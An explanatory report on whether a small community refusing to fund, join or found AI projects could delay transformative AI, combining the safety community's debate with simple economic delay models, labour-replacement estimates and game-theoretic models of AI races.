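# Could a small community delay transformative AI by refusing to fund or build it?

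## What abstaining from AI development means and who proposed it

Abstaining from AI development means voluntarily refusing to fund, join or start projects that make artificial intelligence more capable. People who abstain fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and they do not want to speed up its arrival. Others remain free to do this work. Because abstainers are few and the AI industry is enormous, it is unclear whether, or by how much, they delay powerful AI.

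People inside the industry face the same doubt. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned after three years training models at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and its rival Anthropic (the maker of Claude). He asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions, NDTV reported in *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*.

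### Transformative AI, delay and the people involved

Transformative AI is the usual name for the AI that a small community might try to delay. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has used the term since 2016 for AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is a far bigger change than most readers picture. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On his chart, the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than those associated with the Black Death, both world wars, and the later waves that people call the second and third industrial revolutions.

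Transformative AI is defined by its effects. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the forum where much of this debate took place, contrasts the term with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which describes what a system can do. Because AI changes an economy only once people use it, someone who declines to build products on existing models could in principle hold back the transformation without slowing research.

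Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless find the definition vague. They write that even if machines outperformed people in a wide range of jobs, it is far from obvious what would make the result comparable to the industrial revolution. Delay is the time between the date when transformative AI would have arrived without the abstention and the date when it arrives with it. If those dates were March 2032 and June 2032, the delay would be three months. The vague definition matters little here as long as both dates use the same threshold. Measuring the delay is a harder problem because we can observe only one of the dates, so any figure has to come from a model or from a comparison with something else.

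Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to keep them from causing harm, above all by making them do what people intend, which many call alignment. These aims are distinct, but the results can be hard to separate. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a standard example of safety research. Readers of Soares's 2023 post *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* argued over whether it also speeds AI up. A sceptic asked for a single major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced. Another reader offered Hyena Hierarchy, a model design meant to handle much longer texts, whose inventors cited interpretability work from Anthropic. A citation is weak evidence of decisive influence. The sceptic proposed a better test, which was to measure separately whether a given technique improves safety scores and whether it improves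 general performance.

The safety community is the loose network of researchers, donors and writers who organise around catastrophic risk from AI. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar given, and with longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations is a key moral priority. CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* (2026) describes how these commitments can lead people to build AI rather than abstain, on the reasoning that if the technology is that dangerous, careful people had better control it. Members of the community helped found and finance several leading AI companies for this reason, and the two camps have since drifted apart. By November 2026, Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion and was losing allies who had helped create it, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

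The size of the community depends on whether one counts people who worry about AI or people who would refuse to fund or build it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, so worry at that level extends well beyond the safety community. But a researcher can believe in a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still keep working on AI, so the number who would refuse is the one that matters for abstention.

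### Bans, agreed pauses and individual withdrawal

Proposals to slow AI differ in whom they bind. The clearest statement of this comes from a critic of abstention who writes under the pseudonym 307th. 307th (2023), in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, divides the ways of slowing AI into three:

- Government enforcement covers national regulation as well as international bans, for instance on models above a certain size. It applies to everyone, or at least to a large group whose members need not care about AI risk.
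- Voluntary co-ordination would be a pact in which, say, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all halted capabilities work for a time. Only organisations that worry about the risk would sign.
- Individual withdrawal is a person's own decision to stay out of the field, or to keep a result unpublished, for fear of speeding AI up.

Abstention here means individual withdrawal from AI development. Unlike a ban, it leaves developers who think the danger is imaginary free to continue, perhaps with less competition for staff and customers. 307th concludes that as long as people disagree about the risk, individual withdrawal can slow AI but cannot stop it. That seems right, so evidence that a worldwide moratorium would delay AI by ten years doesn't show how much delay a few hundred refusals would cause.

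Some people combine unilateral action with calls for government action. Coxon withdrew his own labour, but he also wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own. He also told NDTV, in *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, that no single company can fix the problem and that the United States and China will have to co-ordinate. A company that slows down alone is abstaining on a larger scale than an individual, and it is just as exposed to rivals who don't slow down. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a five-part plan for legislation in late 2026, together with a list of steps that Anthropic had already taken unilaterally.

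### What abstainers withhold

Abstaining means, first, refusing to work on AI, but there is little agreement on which jobs that covers. A job-seeker who read Soares's post asked whether it ruled out interface work at OpenAI, infrastructure at a second-rank AI company, a hedge fund with AI holdings, or a post at Google unrelated to AI. Another reader replied that building applications on existing models was fine, but that no one should do even interface or infrastructure work for a company that advances the frontier. Mowshowitz is stricter in advice that 307th quotes. He ranks direct work on capabilities as worst, along with directly funding it, and counts applications as a lesser harm because their revenue pays for more capabilities work. He therefore considers more promising applications more worrying.

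Requests to withhold money cover both venture capital for young companies and shares in listed ones. A commenter on a post by Benjamin Todd on the Effective Altruism Forum urged safety donors to divest, and compared those who hold AI stocks to climate donors who invest in oil. Others support "mission hedging", in which a charity buys shares in the companies it opposes so that it has more to spend if they thrive, which is when its work is most needed. A contributor to *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, a thread on the same forum, argued that the shares are worth holding if safety work will be shorter of cash than the technology companies, but that divestment may be right, even at a loss, if the companies will be shorter.

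That condition has become much less favorable to divestment. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The winner in the title is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who backed Anthropic at the start and has since said that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control. His refusal to invest would have had more effect in the early funding rounds than it could now.

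The request not to found AI companies is mostly made in hindsight. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, reported in a comment replying to 307th that many people are very confident the world would be better if the big AI companies, especially OpenAI, had never existed.

Some abstainers also withhold results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety organisations, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its research private unless it saw a specific safety reason to release it. Soares, a leading figure there, later encouraged interpretability researchers to withhold findings that could significantly advance capabilities. Byrnes follows a narrower rule. If an idea is important and anyone building AGI would have to discover it anyway, he waits for someone else to publish it. He loses little by waiting, but by his own reasoning the delay lasts only until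 someone else has the idea.

The mildest form of abstention is avoiding publicity. Soares praised DeepMind for publicizing its achievements less after about 2016, even though this probably weakened its own position. Mowshowitz also disapproves of hype, but he doubts that anyone without a large audience can do much harm with it.

### The debate since 2022

By 2022 the norm against speeding up AI was popular in the safety community, but few people there supported actively slowing it down. The blogger Scott Alexander collected the reasons for this reluctance, which Grace summarises: restraint would mostly slow careful developers and leave AI development to reckless ones, a worldwide agreement looked very hard to reach, and campaigning for a slowdown would alienate friends in the AI companies whose goodwill keeps safety on the agenda there.

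Grace answered in December 2022. She tentatively guessed that some effort to slow AI is worthwhile, and argued more firmly that a community willing to try designing a safe superintelligence should not dismiss a slowdown as too ambitious. She also used simple game-theory models to question whether AI developers are in an arms race. Abstention comes first on her list of methods, and she notes that people often consider it already. Most of the list consists of ways to change what other people do.

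A few months later, Soares asked everyone who pushes the frontier of capabilities directly and for its own sake to stop until people understand what they are building. He thinks humanity must build AGI eventually, so he did not ask for a permanent halt, and he exempted safety researchers whose work advances capabilities as a side effect. One reader objected that this exemption excuses everybody, because hardly anyone who would read the post thinks their own work is the harmful kind.

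In October 2023, 307th argued that withdrawing from AI development as an individual nearly always does more harm than good. If people worried about AI left the field, people who were not worried would build the most powerful systems, companies would hire fewer safety researchers, and the field's leading experts would tell governments they saw no danger. The benefit would be slower AI development, but 307th left readers to judge how much slower.

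In the comments, Byrnes accepted that most of the downsides of abstaining were real but wanted people to weigh them case by case, since some actions speed AI up a great deal for almost no gain in safety. Another commenter disputed the point about expertise, arguing that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI researchers who warn of the danger, are credible precisely because they do not work for a leading AI company. 307th replied that both had earned their standing by publishing capabilities research, which abstainers now discourage young people from doing. The reply has some force if transformative AI is decades away, but much less if it is a few years away, because young researchers would not have time to earn similar standing.

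Much of this debate is about whether delay is good, which is a separate question from how much delay, if any, abstention would cause. Grace thinks even a short delay is valuable. She cites a guess by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. She replies that this would give eight billion people another year to improve matters. But a reader of Soares's post called it antisocial not to advance AI, because delay prolongs misery that the technology could end. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes even a successful global moratorium because a government strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

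### Four routes to delay

Abstention could affect that date in four ways:

- Fewer able people: the field makes its discoveries more slowly if some of its best potential researchers stay away.
- Less early money: a company that cannot raise its first funds from sympathetic investors starts later, grows more slowly or never starts.
- Lower prestige: if respected people treat capabilities work as disreputable, others who do not share their fears may avoid it too.
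- Example or bargaining power: people who refuse, or who threaten to leave, may inspire imitators or win concessions from employers and governments.

Withholding labour and money matters only to the extent that nobody else supplies them. The replacement fraction is the share that others do supply, adjusted for quality, and the closer it is to one, the less effect abstention has. The effect also depends on how much the people abstaining would have contributed. One commenter on 307th's post put the net contribution of safety researchers to AI progress at effectively zero, while another thought it clear that some members of the community had already brought powerful AI significantly closer. If the first is right, abstention by these researchers would take almost nothing away from the field. On the second view, abstention could take away more, but only if the few people who made the difference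 took part.

A small community could in principle have a large effect through prestige and example, because both influence people outside it. Grace expects widespread concern to reduce participation even among many people who don't share it, and she points out that a small core can sustain a social norm if everyone else fears the penalty for ignoring it. 307th expects nearly the reverse, that each worried researcher who leaves will make the remaining field more confident that there is nothing to worry about.

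## How much slower progress gets when some people and money are withheld

This report uses its own simple model to illustrate how the length of the delay depends on the share of work that abstainers withhold and the fraction of that work that others replace. Nobody knows the true values well enough to forecast with the model, but it shows which facts matter most.

### From lost researchers to lost time

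Suppose that transformative AI requires a fixed amount of research, and that the speed of that research depends on how many people work on it. Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the speed, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists represent this by raising research labour to a power λ (lambda), usually below 1. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to double its speed, and losing a quarter of them slows it by only about 13 per cent.

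Now suppose that a community leaves, taking with it a share s of the labour, and that others make up a fraction ρ (rho) of the loss. This ρ is the replacement fraction. The field permanently loses s(1 − ρ) of its labour, and its rate falls to a fraction f of the old one:

f = (1 − s(1 − ρ))^λ

If the remaining work would have taken T years at a constant rate, and withholding people and money cuts that rate to a fraction f of what it was, the work takes T/f years. The delay is T(1/f − 1) years.

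But if the field's rate of progress grows at g a year, the delay cannot exceed ln(1/f)/g, where ln is the natural logarithm, no matter how far off transformative AI is. This is how long the field takes to grow back to the rate it had when the people left. After that, the smaller field makes the same progress the larger one would have made, slightly later.

The table shows two cases with λ = 0.5. One is a small field twenty years from its goal, in which the community does much of the work. The other is a large field five years from its goal. In the last row, g is 0.5, so the rate of progress multiplies by about 1.65 every year.

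| | Early, small field | Large field |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labour that leaves (s) | 30% | 5% |
| Fraction that others replace (ρ) | 30% | 50% |
| Labour lost for good | 21% | 2.5% |
| Years remaining (T) | 20 | 5 |
| Delay at a constant rate | about 2.5 years | about 23 days |
| Longest delay if g = 0.5 | under 3 months | about 9 days |

If work proceeds at a constant rate, the delay in the early case is about forty times longer. The longer wait accounts for a factor of four, and the greater loss of labour for a factor of about ten. If the field grows quickly, the longer wait adds very little to the delay, because most of the work happens near the end, when the field is many times larger than when people left.

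### Why growth matters so much

For AI, g has recently been close to 0.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gathers estimates of how fast the inputs to AI research are growing. Total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The paper's own calculations assume that total research effort triples each year. With λ at 0.5, that makes progress about 1.7 times faster each year, so g is about 0.55.

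When the growth comes from extra research effort, λ cancels out of the ceiling. If effort grows at n a year, then g equals λ times n, so λ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The ceiling is then the time the field needs to replace the lost effort through ordinary growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or a little under 7 per cent a year. In a field growing that slowly, permanently losing 2.5 per cent of the effort could delay progress by up to four and a half months. In a field that triples its effort every year, the same loss could delay progress by about eight days.

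The delay reaches even eight days only if the abstainers would have kept their share of the field as it grew, which requires new sympathisers to keep joining them. If they are a fixed group, their share shrinks as everyone else hires. With the other assumptions unchanged and five years remaining, a one-off loss of 2.5 per cent of today's labour delays the finish by about half a day. So a norm that keeps discouraging new entrants causes a much longer delay than a single walkout of the same initial size.

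However, the ceilings are too low if growth stops early. Staff and chips cannot triple every year for two decades, and once growth stops, the constant-rate formula applies to the remaining work.

These delay estimates are also too low if the field's growth depends on its progress. Hiring plans and chip factories run partly on fixed schedules, so they continue when research slows. But some growth comes from AI itself, because better models help researchers write code and bring in revenue that buys more chips. That growth comes later if research slows. In a field that sped up only because of its own past progress, the constant-rate formula would hold throughout, and the delay in the large field would be 23 days instead of 9.

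As a rough measure of the first loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in model capabilities, on an index that the research institute Epoch AI maintains, has recently raised AI research productivity by around 9 per cent. If the increase were 15 per cent, progress would keep accelerating without any extra staff or chips. They stress that both figures are uncertain and think the loop is getting stronger. For now, AI progress still relies on outside growth, which puts the large-field delay between 9 and 23 days on these inputs.

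Abstaining would cause a longer delay if it lowered the growth rate than if it removed a fixed share of the labour. If the growth rate g were 0.49 instead of 0.50 for twenty years, the finish would move back by more than four months, which is longer than the delay from losing a fifth of the labour in the early case. Refusing to found or finance a company could therefore cause more delay than the loss of the founders' own labour would, if the company would have drawn many others into the field and nobody else would have started it.

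### How much progress depends on the number of researchers

Economists have tried to measure λ for decades. They usually start from an equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research input, θ is a constant, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The value of β doesn't affect the delay, because harder ideas add the same amount to the remaining work whether or not anyone abstains.

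Estimates of λ vary widely. Bloom and colleagues assume a value of 1 in their main analysis, while noting that economists have reached no consensus, and repeat the analysis with 3/4 to check that their conclusions hold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses 3/4 for its projections, although Bloom and colleagues chose that value as a robustness check and did not measure it. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates ranging from 0.10 to 0.85. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published studies and found an average of around 0.2, with some sign of publication bias. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research by labour, as this report does.

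At a constant rate, a λ of 0.2 cuts the delay to about a year in the early case and 9 days in the large field. A λ of 0.75 raises it to nearly four years in the early case and 35 days in the large field. No plausible λ produces a delay of years in the large field.

These studies may well measure very little. Erdil and colleagues found that the data often cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers make no detectable difference. This doesn't show that researchers are useless, because the studies may have counted the wrong people or left out something else that was driving progress. A study of chess programs, for instance, could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing software, and could easily overlook the growing computing power available for experiments.

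The value of λ probably also changes with the size of the field. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a forum post that compares imaginary AI companies, uses an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Both values are assumptions, but it makes sense for the exponent to fall as a company grows, because it becomes more likely that someone else is already trying the next idea.

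Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that at any given moment there is a limit to how much research a field can do in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, then install them, then test them. If AI research were already at such a limit, losing some researchers would not slow it. But Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter constraint, and he says hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit rises.

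Labour is also only one of the inputs to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend efficiently, an input's share of the cost roughly measures how much the output depends on it. Losing 3 per cent of the researchers would then reduce research effort by only 1 per cent, and the 23-day delay in the large field would shrink to about 8 days.

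That calculation assumes companies can partly make up for missing people with more computing. They may not be able to, since extra chips are of little use to a team that has run out of good experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt they found to measure how well labour and computing substitute for each other in AI research was inconclusive.

### How large a share could a small community withhold?

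No public figures show exactly how many people worked on AI capabilities in 2025 or 2026. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates for whole companies, which include staff who do no research, and they ask developers to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers. One rough guess from the safety debate is that more than ten people are trying to improve capabilities for every one trying to improve safety. If that is right, and every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, they would make up at most about a tenth of the enlarged field. The 5 per cent share used in the large-field case would then mean that about half of them would otherwise have worked on capabilities.

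The imaginary frontier company in *Slow corporations* has 4,000 researchers and engineers, so five per cent of its staff is 200 people. Persuading that many to quit would take a well-organised campaign, and the company could presumably start recruiting replacements immediately.

A headcount can be misleading because some researchers contribute more than others. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, so a researcher who earns twice as much counts twice as much. If the 200 people who leave earn three times as much as the other 3,800, and their pay reflects what they contribute, they supply almost 14 per cent of the labour. If nobody could replace them, the delay over five years at a constant rate would be about four and a half months, compared with 23 days for the ordinary 5 per cent.

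AI systems now do part of the research too, though it is unclear how much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain when it released Claude Mythos Preview, and separately said that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and counting lines of code is a bad way to measure research, but all of these figures suggest that AI's contribution is growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

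How much abstention slows progress depends on whether AI helps researchers or does their work for them. If AI doubles every researcher's output, the abstainers' share of the total stays the same, because each person who leaves takes away twice as much work. If AI does half of the work by itself, 5 per cent of the human labour is only 2.5 per cent of the total, and the delay falls from 23 days to about 12. AI might instead take over the routine tasks and leave people with the parts it does badly, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Those people would then be the bottleneck, and losing them would slow progress more than before.

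As for money, Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of several companies' research computing budgets but no record of how these have changed over time. A hypothetical share sale suggests how little a modest boycott would change. Suppose an AI company tries to raise $80 billion, investors sympathetic to the boycott refuse to buy $1 billion of the shares, and other buyers replace nine-tenths of that money. The company would raise about 0.1 per cent less. If its research budget fell short by the same proportion every year for five years, with λ at 0.5 and a constant rate, the company would finish about a day late. The field as a whole would be delayed less, because the company's rivals would keep their full budgets.

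Withholding money may reduce research by less than the amount withheld. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is already spending heavily, extra money partly drives up prices, so doubling the budget does not buy twice the research. If investors pull out, some of the loss should likewise take the form of lower pay for researchers who keep working.

### Who fills the empty places

When a qualified person turns down a job at an AI company, the company offers it to the next candidate. The company loses the difference between the two candidates' work, plus the weeks or months of work missed while the job was unfilled. For most jobs the difference between candidates is small, so people often say that refusing a job changes nothing because somebody else will take it.

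When a company replaces someone who refuses to work on AI, the field doesn't necessarily recover the loss. If the replacement comes from a rival, the rival has a vacancy and the field is still one person short. The vacancy passes from employer to employer until someone joins from outside AI or an employer leaves the job unfilled. Having fewer willing workers also raises pay, which attracts newcomers but leads some employers to hire fewer people.

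Textbook supply and demand gives a formula for the outcome when the withdrawal is small:

ρ = e/(e + d)

When pay rises by 1 per cent, the number of willing outsiders rises by e per cent and employers cut their hiring by d per cent. If e and d are equal, others replace half of the loss, as in the large-field case. The 30 per cent in the early case fits a field that outsiders find hard to enter.

It is therefore hard to deprive rich employers of staff. A company with tens of billions of dollars to spend will barely cut its hiring when salaries rise. If d is only a quarter of e, other people make up 80 per cent of the loss, and the delay in the large field falls from 23 days to about 9, even at a constant rate. Abstention has become less effective in this respect too, as investors have put large sums into AI.

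By the same formula, if higher pay brings in no more people with a given skill, e is zero and so is ρ, which means that nobody replaces the people who withhold that skill. This may be close to true of the very best researchers, at least for some years. *Slow corporations* supposes that its imaginary company employs about a fifth of the thousand best people in the world, while most of its staff are ordinary technology workers hired quickly at high salaries. The post adds that real AI companies effectively cannot get much better researchers than they already have by paying more. A company can still outbid a rival for a top researcher, but the rival cannot replace that researcher either.

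This is a strong argument that a small group could matter, but only if its members have the rare skill, so two hundred sympathetic software engineers would not qualify. The best evidence on how much losing its leading scientists harms a field comes from outside AI, including cases where they died unexpectedly.

People can be hard to replace because of what they believe. Before the leading AI companies existed, few machine-learning researchers took human-level AI seriously as a goal. Members of the safety community did, so they made up a much larger share of the people trying to build it than of AI researchers in general. An employer could fairly easily find equally good programmers, but not people willing to bet a career on an idea that most of the field considered silly. By the mid-2020s that willingness was common in the industry, so it no longer made anyone hard to replace.

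Ideas can be replaced too, so the delay from withholding one depends on how long others take to find it. A small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, a few years before it became widely known. Some safety researchers take this as proof that a useful technique can go unnoticed for years. Others think the technique was so obvious and easy to adopt that the wait made little difference to later progress.

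### Does a year lost early mean a year lost at the end?

Progress that a field has missed can be easier to make later. While researchers neglect a promising line of work, chips get cheaper, students finish their training and companies build products that will need better models. Anyone who returns to the neglected work benefits from all of these changes. This accumulation of unused resources is called an overhang. Because of it, a year of delay today may postpone transformative AI by less than a year.

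The same argument applies to speeding progress up, and safety researchers have used it to defend some capabilities work. One of their estimates is that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring transformative AI forward by about six months. Investment, chip manufacturing and training would all speed up in response, but not by a full year, because each takes time. For example, if GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had appeared in 2010, the field might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, so the ten-year head start would have shrunk to five years.

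The figure of a half is a guess between two extremes, which differ in what drives the field's growth. If growth came entirely from progress itself, a discovery that put the field a year ahead would bring the finish forward by a full year. If growth depended only on the calendar, little of that year would remain by the end. With g at 0.5 and five years to go, a discovery worth a year of the field's current work would bring the finish forward by only about a month. Halving the 9-day ceiling as well would be double counting, because that ceiling already assumes that growth carries on regardless.

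Critics have replied that early gains compound. A discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment today will, at 20 per cent growth a year, be worth more than $12 billion in ten years. This is true, but the rest of the field will have grown just as much by then. Under steady exponential growth, a jump in progress brings every later milestone forward by the same length of time, which is how long the field would have taken to make that progress anyway. Compounding therefore preserves a one-year head start in such a field but doesn't extend it to two years.

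A better objection is that an overhang doesn't always get used. Using it up early does no harm if someone was certain to do so soon anyway and nothing else follows. But impressive results attract new money and people, and working with stronger models leads to further discoveries. In the extreme case, where applying one unused technique is all it takes to build dangerous AI, whoever applies it first brings dangerous AI forward by as long as the technique would otherwise have gone unused.

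Some critics also doubt that the field was bound to take its present course. They think the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 persuaded researchers to pursue ever-larger general models, and that without it they might have spent years on smaller, more specialised systems. If so, a few refusals at the right moment could have delayed progress far longer than it takes to repeat a missing experiment. But it is hard to know in advance which moment that is. Computing power was also getting cheaper regardless of what researchers believed, which gave many groups a reason to try larger models.

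There is little evidence on whether progress slows after a large advance. An informal, unpublished review of past advances in AI and other technologies found no sign that it does, which counts somewhat against the overhang argument. The data were sparse and probably incomplete, and most came from technologies that were still improving steadily.

AI in 2026 can have an overhang even though computing is scarce, because chips already in use can be part of one. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of the institute's work on the subject, includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But according to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025. If their research slowed for a few months, new chips would keep arriving and other customers would use them. A developer with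 a promising new method could later outbid those customers, or divert chips from its own paying users, and recover part of the lost time.

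## How other developers respond when some abstain

The delay estimates so far assume that everyone who stays in the field carries on as before, apart from filling vacancies. But AI companies watch each other, and when one slows down, its rivals might slow down too because they feel less pressure, or speed up because they now have a chance to take the lead. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide, gives some idea of when to expect each response.

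### When it pays to build

Grace describes a game between two developers, each of whom can build a powerful AI or abstain. Building costs 1 unit. If one or both build, there is a probability p that the AI destroys everything, in which case each developer loses 10 units. If the world survives, a sole builder takes 10 units from the other developer, but if both built, neither takes anything.

These rules give each developer the following average payoffs:

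| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer abstains | 0 | −10 |
| Developer builds | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

A developer who abstains while the rival builds loses 10 units whether the rival wins or the disaster happens. If the rival abstains, building is better than abstaining when 9 − 20p is above zero, which means p is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better when −1 − 10p is above −10, which means p is below 0.9. So each developer should always build if p is below 0.45 and never build if p is above 0.9. In between, each does best to match the other. In Grace's example, p is 0.5. Each developer can expect to lose 6 units if both build and nothing if neither does. But a developer who expects the other to build should still build, because abstaining would mean losing 10.

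*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this middle case a trust dilemma and argues that a race between states to build superintelligence would be one. In a trust dilemma, each side will stop if it is sure the other has stopped, so a refusal that rivals can see and believe might end the race. When p is low, Grace's game is instead a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would build even if it knew the other had stopped.

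Abstaining only works if the rival also thinks the danger is high. Suppose one developer puts the probability of disaster at 0.5 and the other puts it at 0.1. The optimist expects to gain 7 units by building if the rival abstains, and to lose 2 instead of 10 by building if the rival builds, so the optimist builds in either case. The worried developer expects this and does better to build too. Only someone who puts the probability above 0.9 has a reason to abstain whatever the rival does. Moderately worried people therefore have an argument for joining the race, much like the one that led members of the safety community to help found AI companies.

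Grace says she made up the payoffs. Losing everything is surely much worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. If destruction means losing 200 units instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45 per cent to about 4 per cent. A developer who shares the median researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent would then not want to build alone. The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent. Once its rival is building, a developer cannot change the danger to the world, so the size of the disaster does not affect its choice.

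*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds the same effect in a more elaborate model of a race that is already under way. The harm from a catastrophe that hits everyone cancels out of each player's decision, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race. Tan contrasts this with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

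Both Tan's result and the fixed 90 per cent threshold assume that a second builder adds no danger. If each builder instead adds an independent chance of disaster, joining raises the risk for everyone, including the developer who joins. With destruction still at 200 units, a developer would then refuse to build whenever p was above about 4.5 per cent, even if its rival was already building. Assuming no added danger is more reasonable if the first system past some threshold determines the outcome, because a second system then adds little risk. Independent risks are the better assumption if any of several systems could cause a disaster by itself.

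The gain from winning may also be smaller than developers think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the winner of a race gets a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of its own AI, and that racing makes keeping control less likely. If the winner in Grace's original game gains 5 units instead of 10, building alone is no longer worthwhile once p reaches about 27 per cent.

### When a leader slows down

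Real developers can slow down by degrees and change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can adjust their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only if the more capable firm's AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle.

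They find three zones of danger, much like Grace's. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In the middle zone, the firms may settle into racing or into keeping pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's middle-zone examples, a firm with a small lead slows development to match the pace of safety progress until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe indefinitely. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again, and its expected profits are only about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced from the start. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, while a long gap between finishing a model and releasing it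 makes restraint harder, because a firm can race in secret for longer.

People who quit the field for good cannot copy the leader's strategy, because they cannot threaten to start building again. A firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival does not follow, and the rival knows this. One of the arrangements Fudenberg and Koh describe relies on that threat. Both firms hold back, and if either speeds up, both race from then on.

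*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far rivals might follow a firm that slows down alone. Its model starts with every AI company devoting half of its resources to research. When one company cuts its research to almost nothing, the others reduce theirs from 50 per cent to 35 per cent, so the replacement fraction is negative. But the risk of catastrophe falls only to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every company. The company that cuts back first is an entire frontier developer, so a few hundred resignations would produce this response only if they crippled one.

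*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants competed in a mock race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices. They also reacted to what their opponents did and feared falling behind. This fits the idea that restraint can spread from one developer to another, but it also suggests that a company that slows down alone will struggle to keep to its decision. However, an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, so the results are little evidence of how people act when everyone shares the danger.

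### Why it is hard for a few developers to hold the line

Both of these game-theory models include only two developers. With more developers, the chance that all of them abstain falls quickly. If ten developers decide independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of abstaining, the chance that all ten abstain is only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). For an even chance that all ten abstain, each would need about a 93 per cent chance of abstaining. With thirty developers at 90 per cent each, the chance that all abstain is about 4 per cent.

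Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if everyone means well. They imagine several people who could each take some step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to take it only if it would do good, but each estimates its value with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of N people goes ahead is:

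1 − (1 − p)^N

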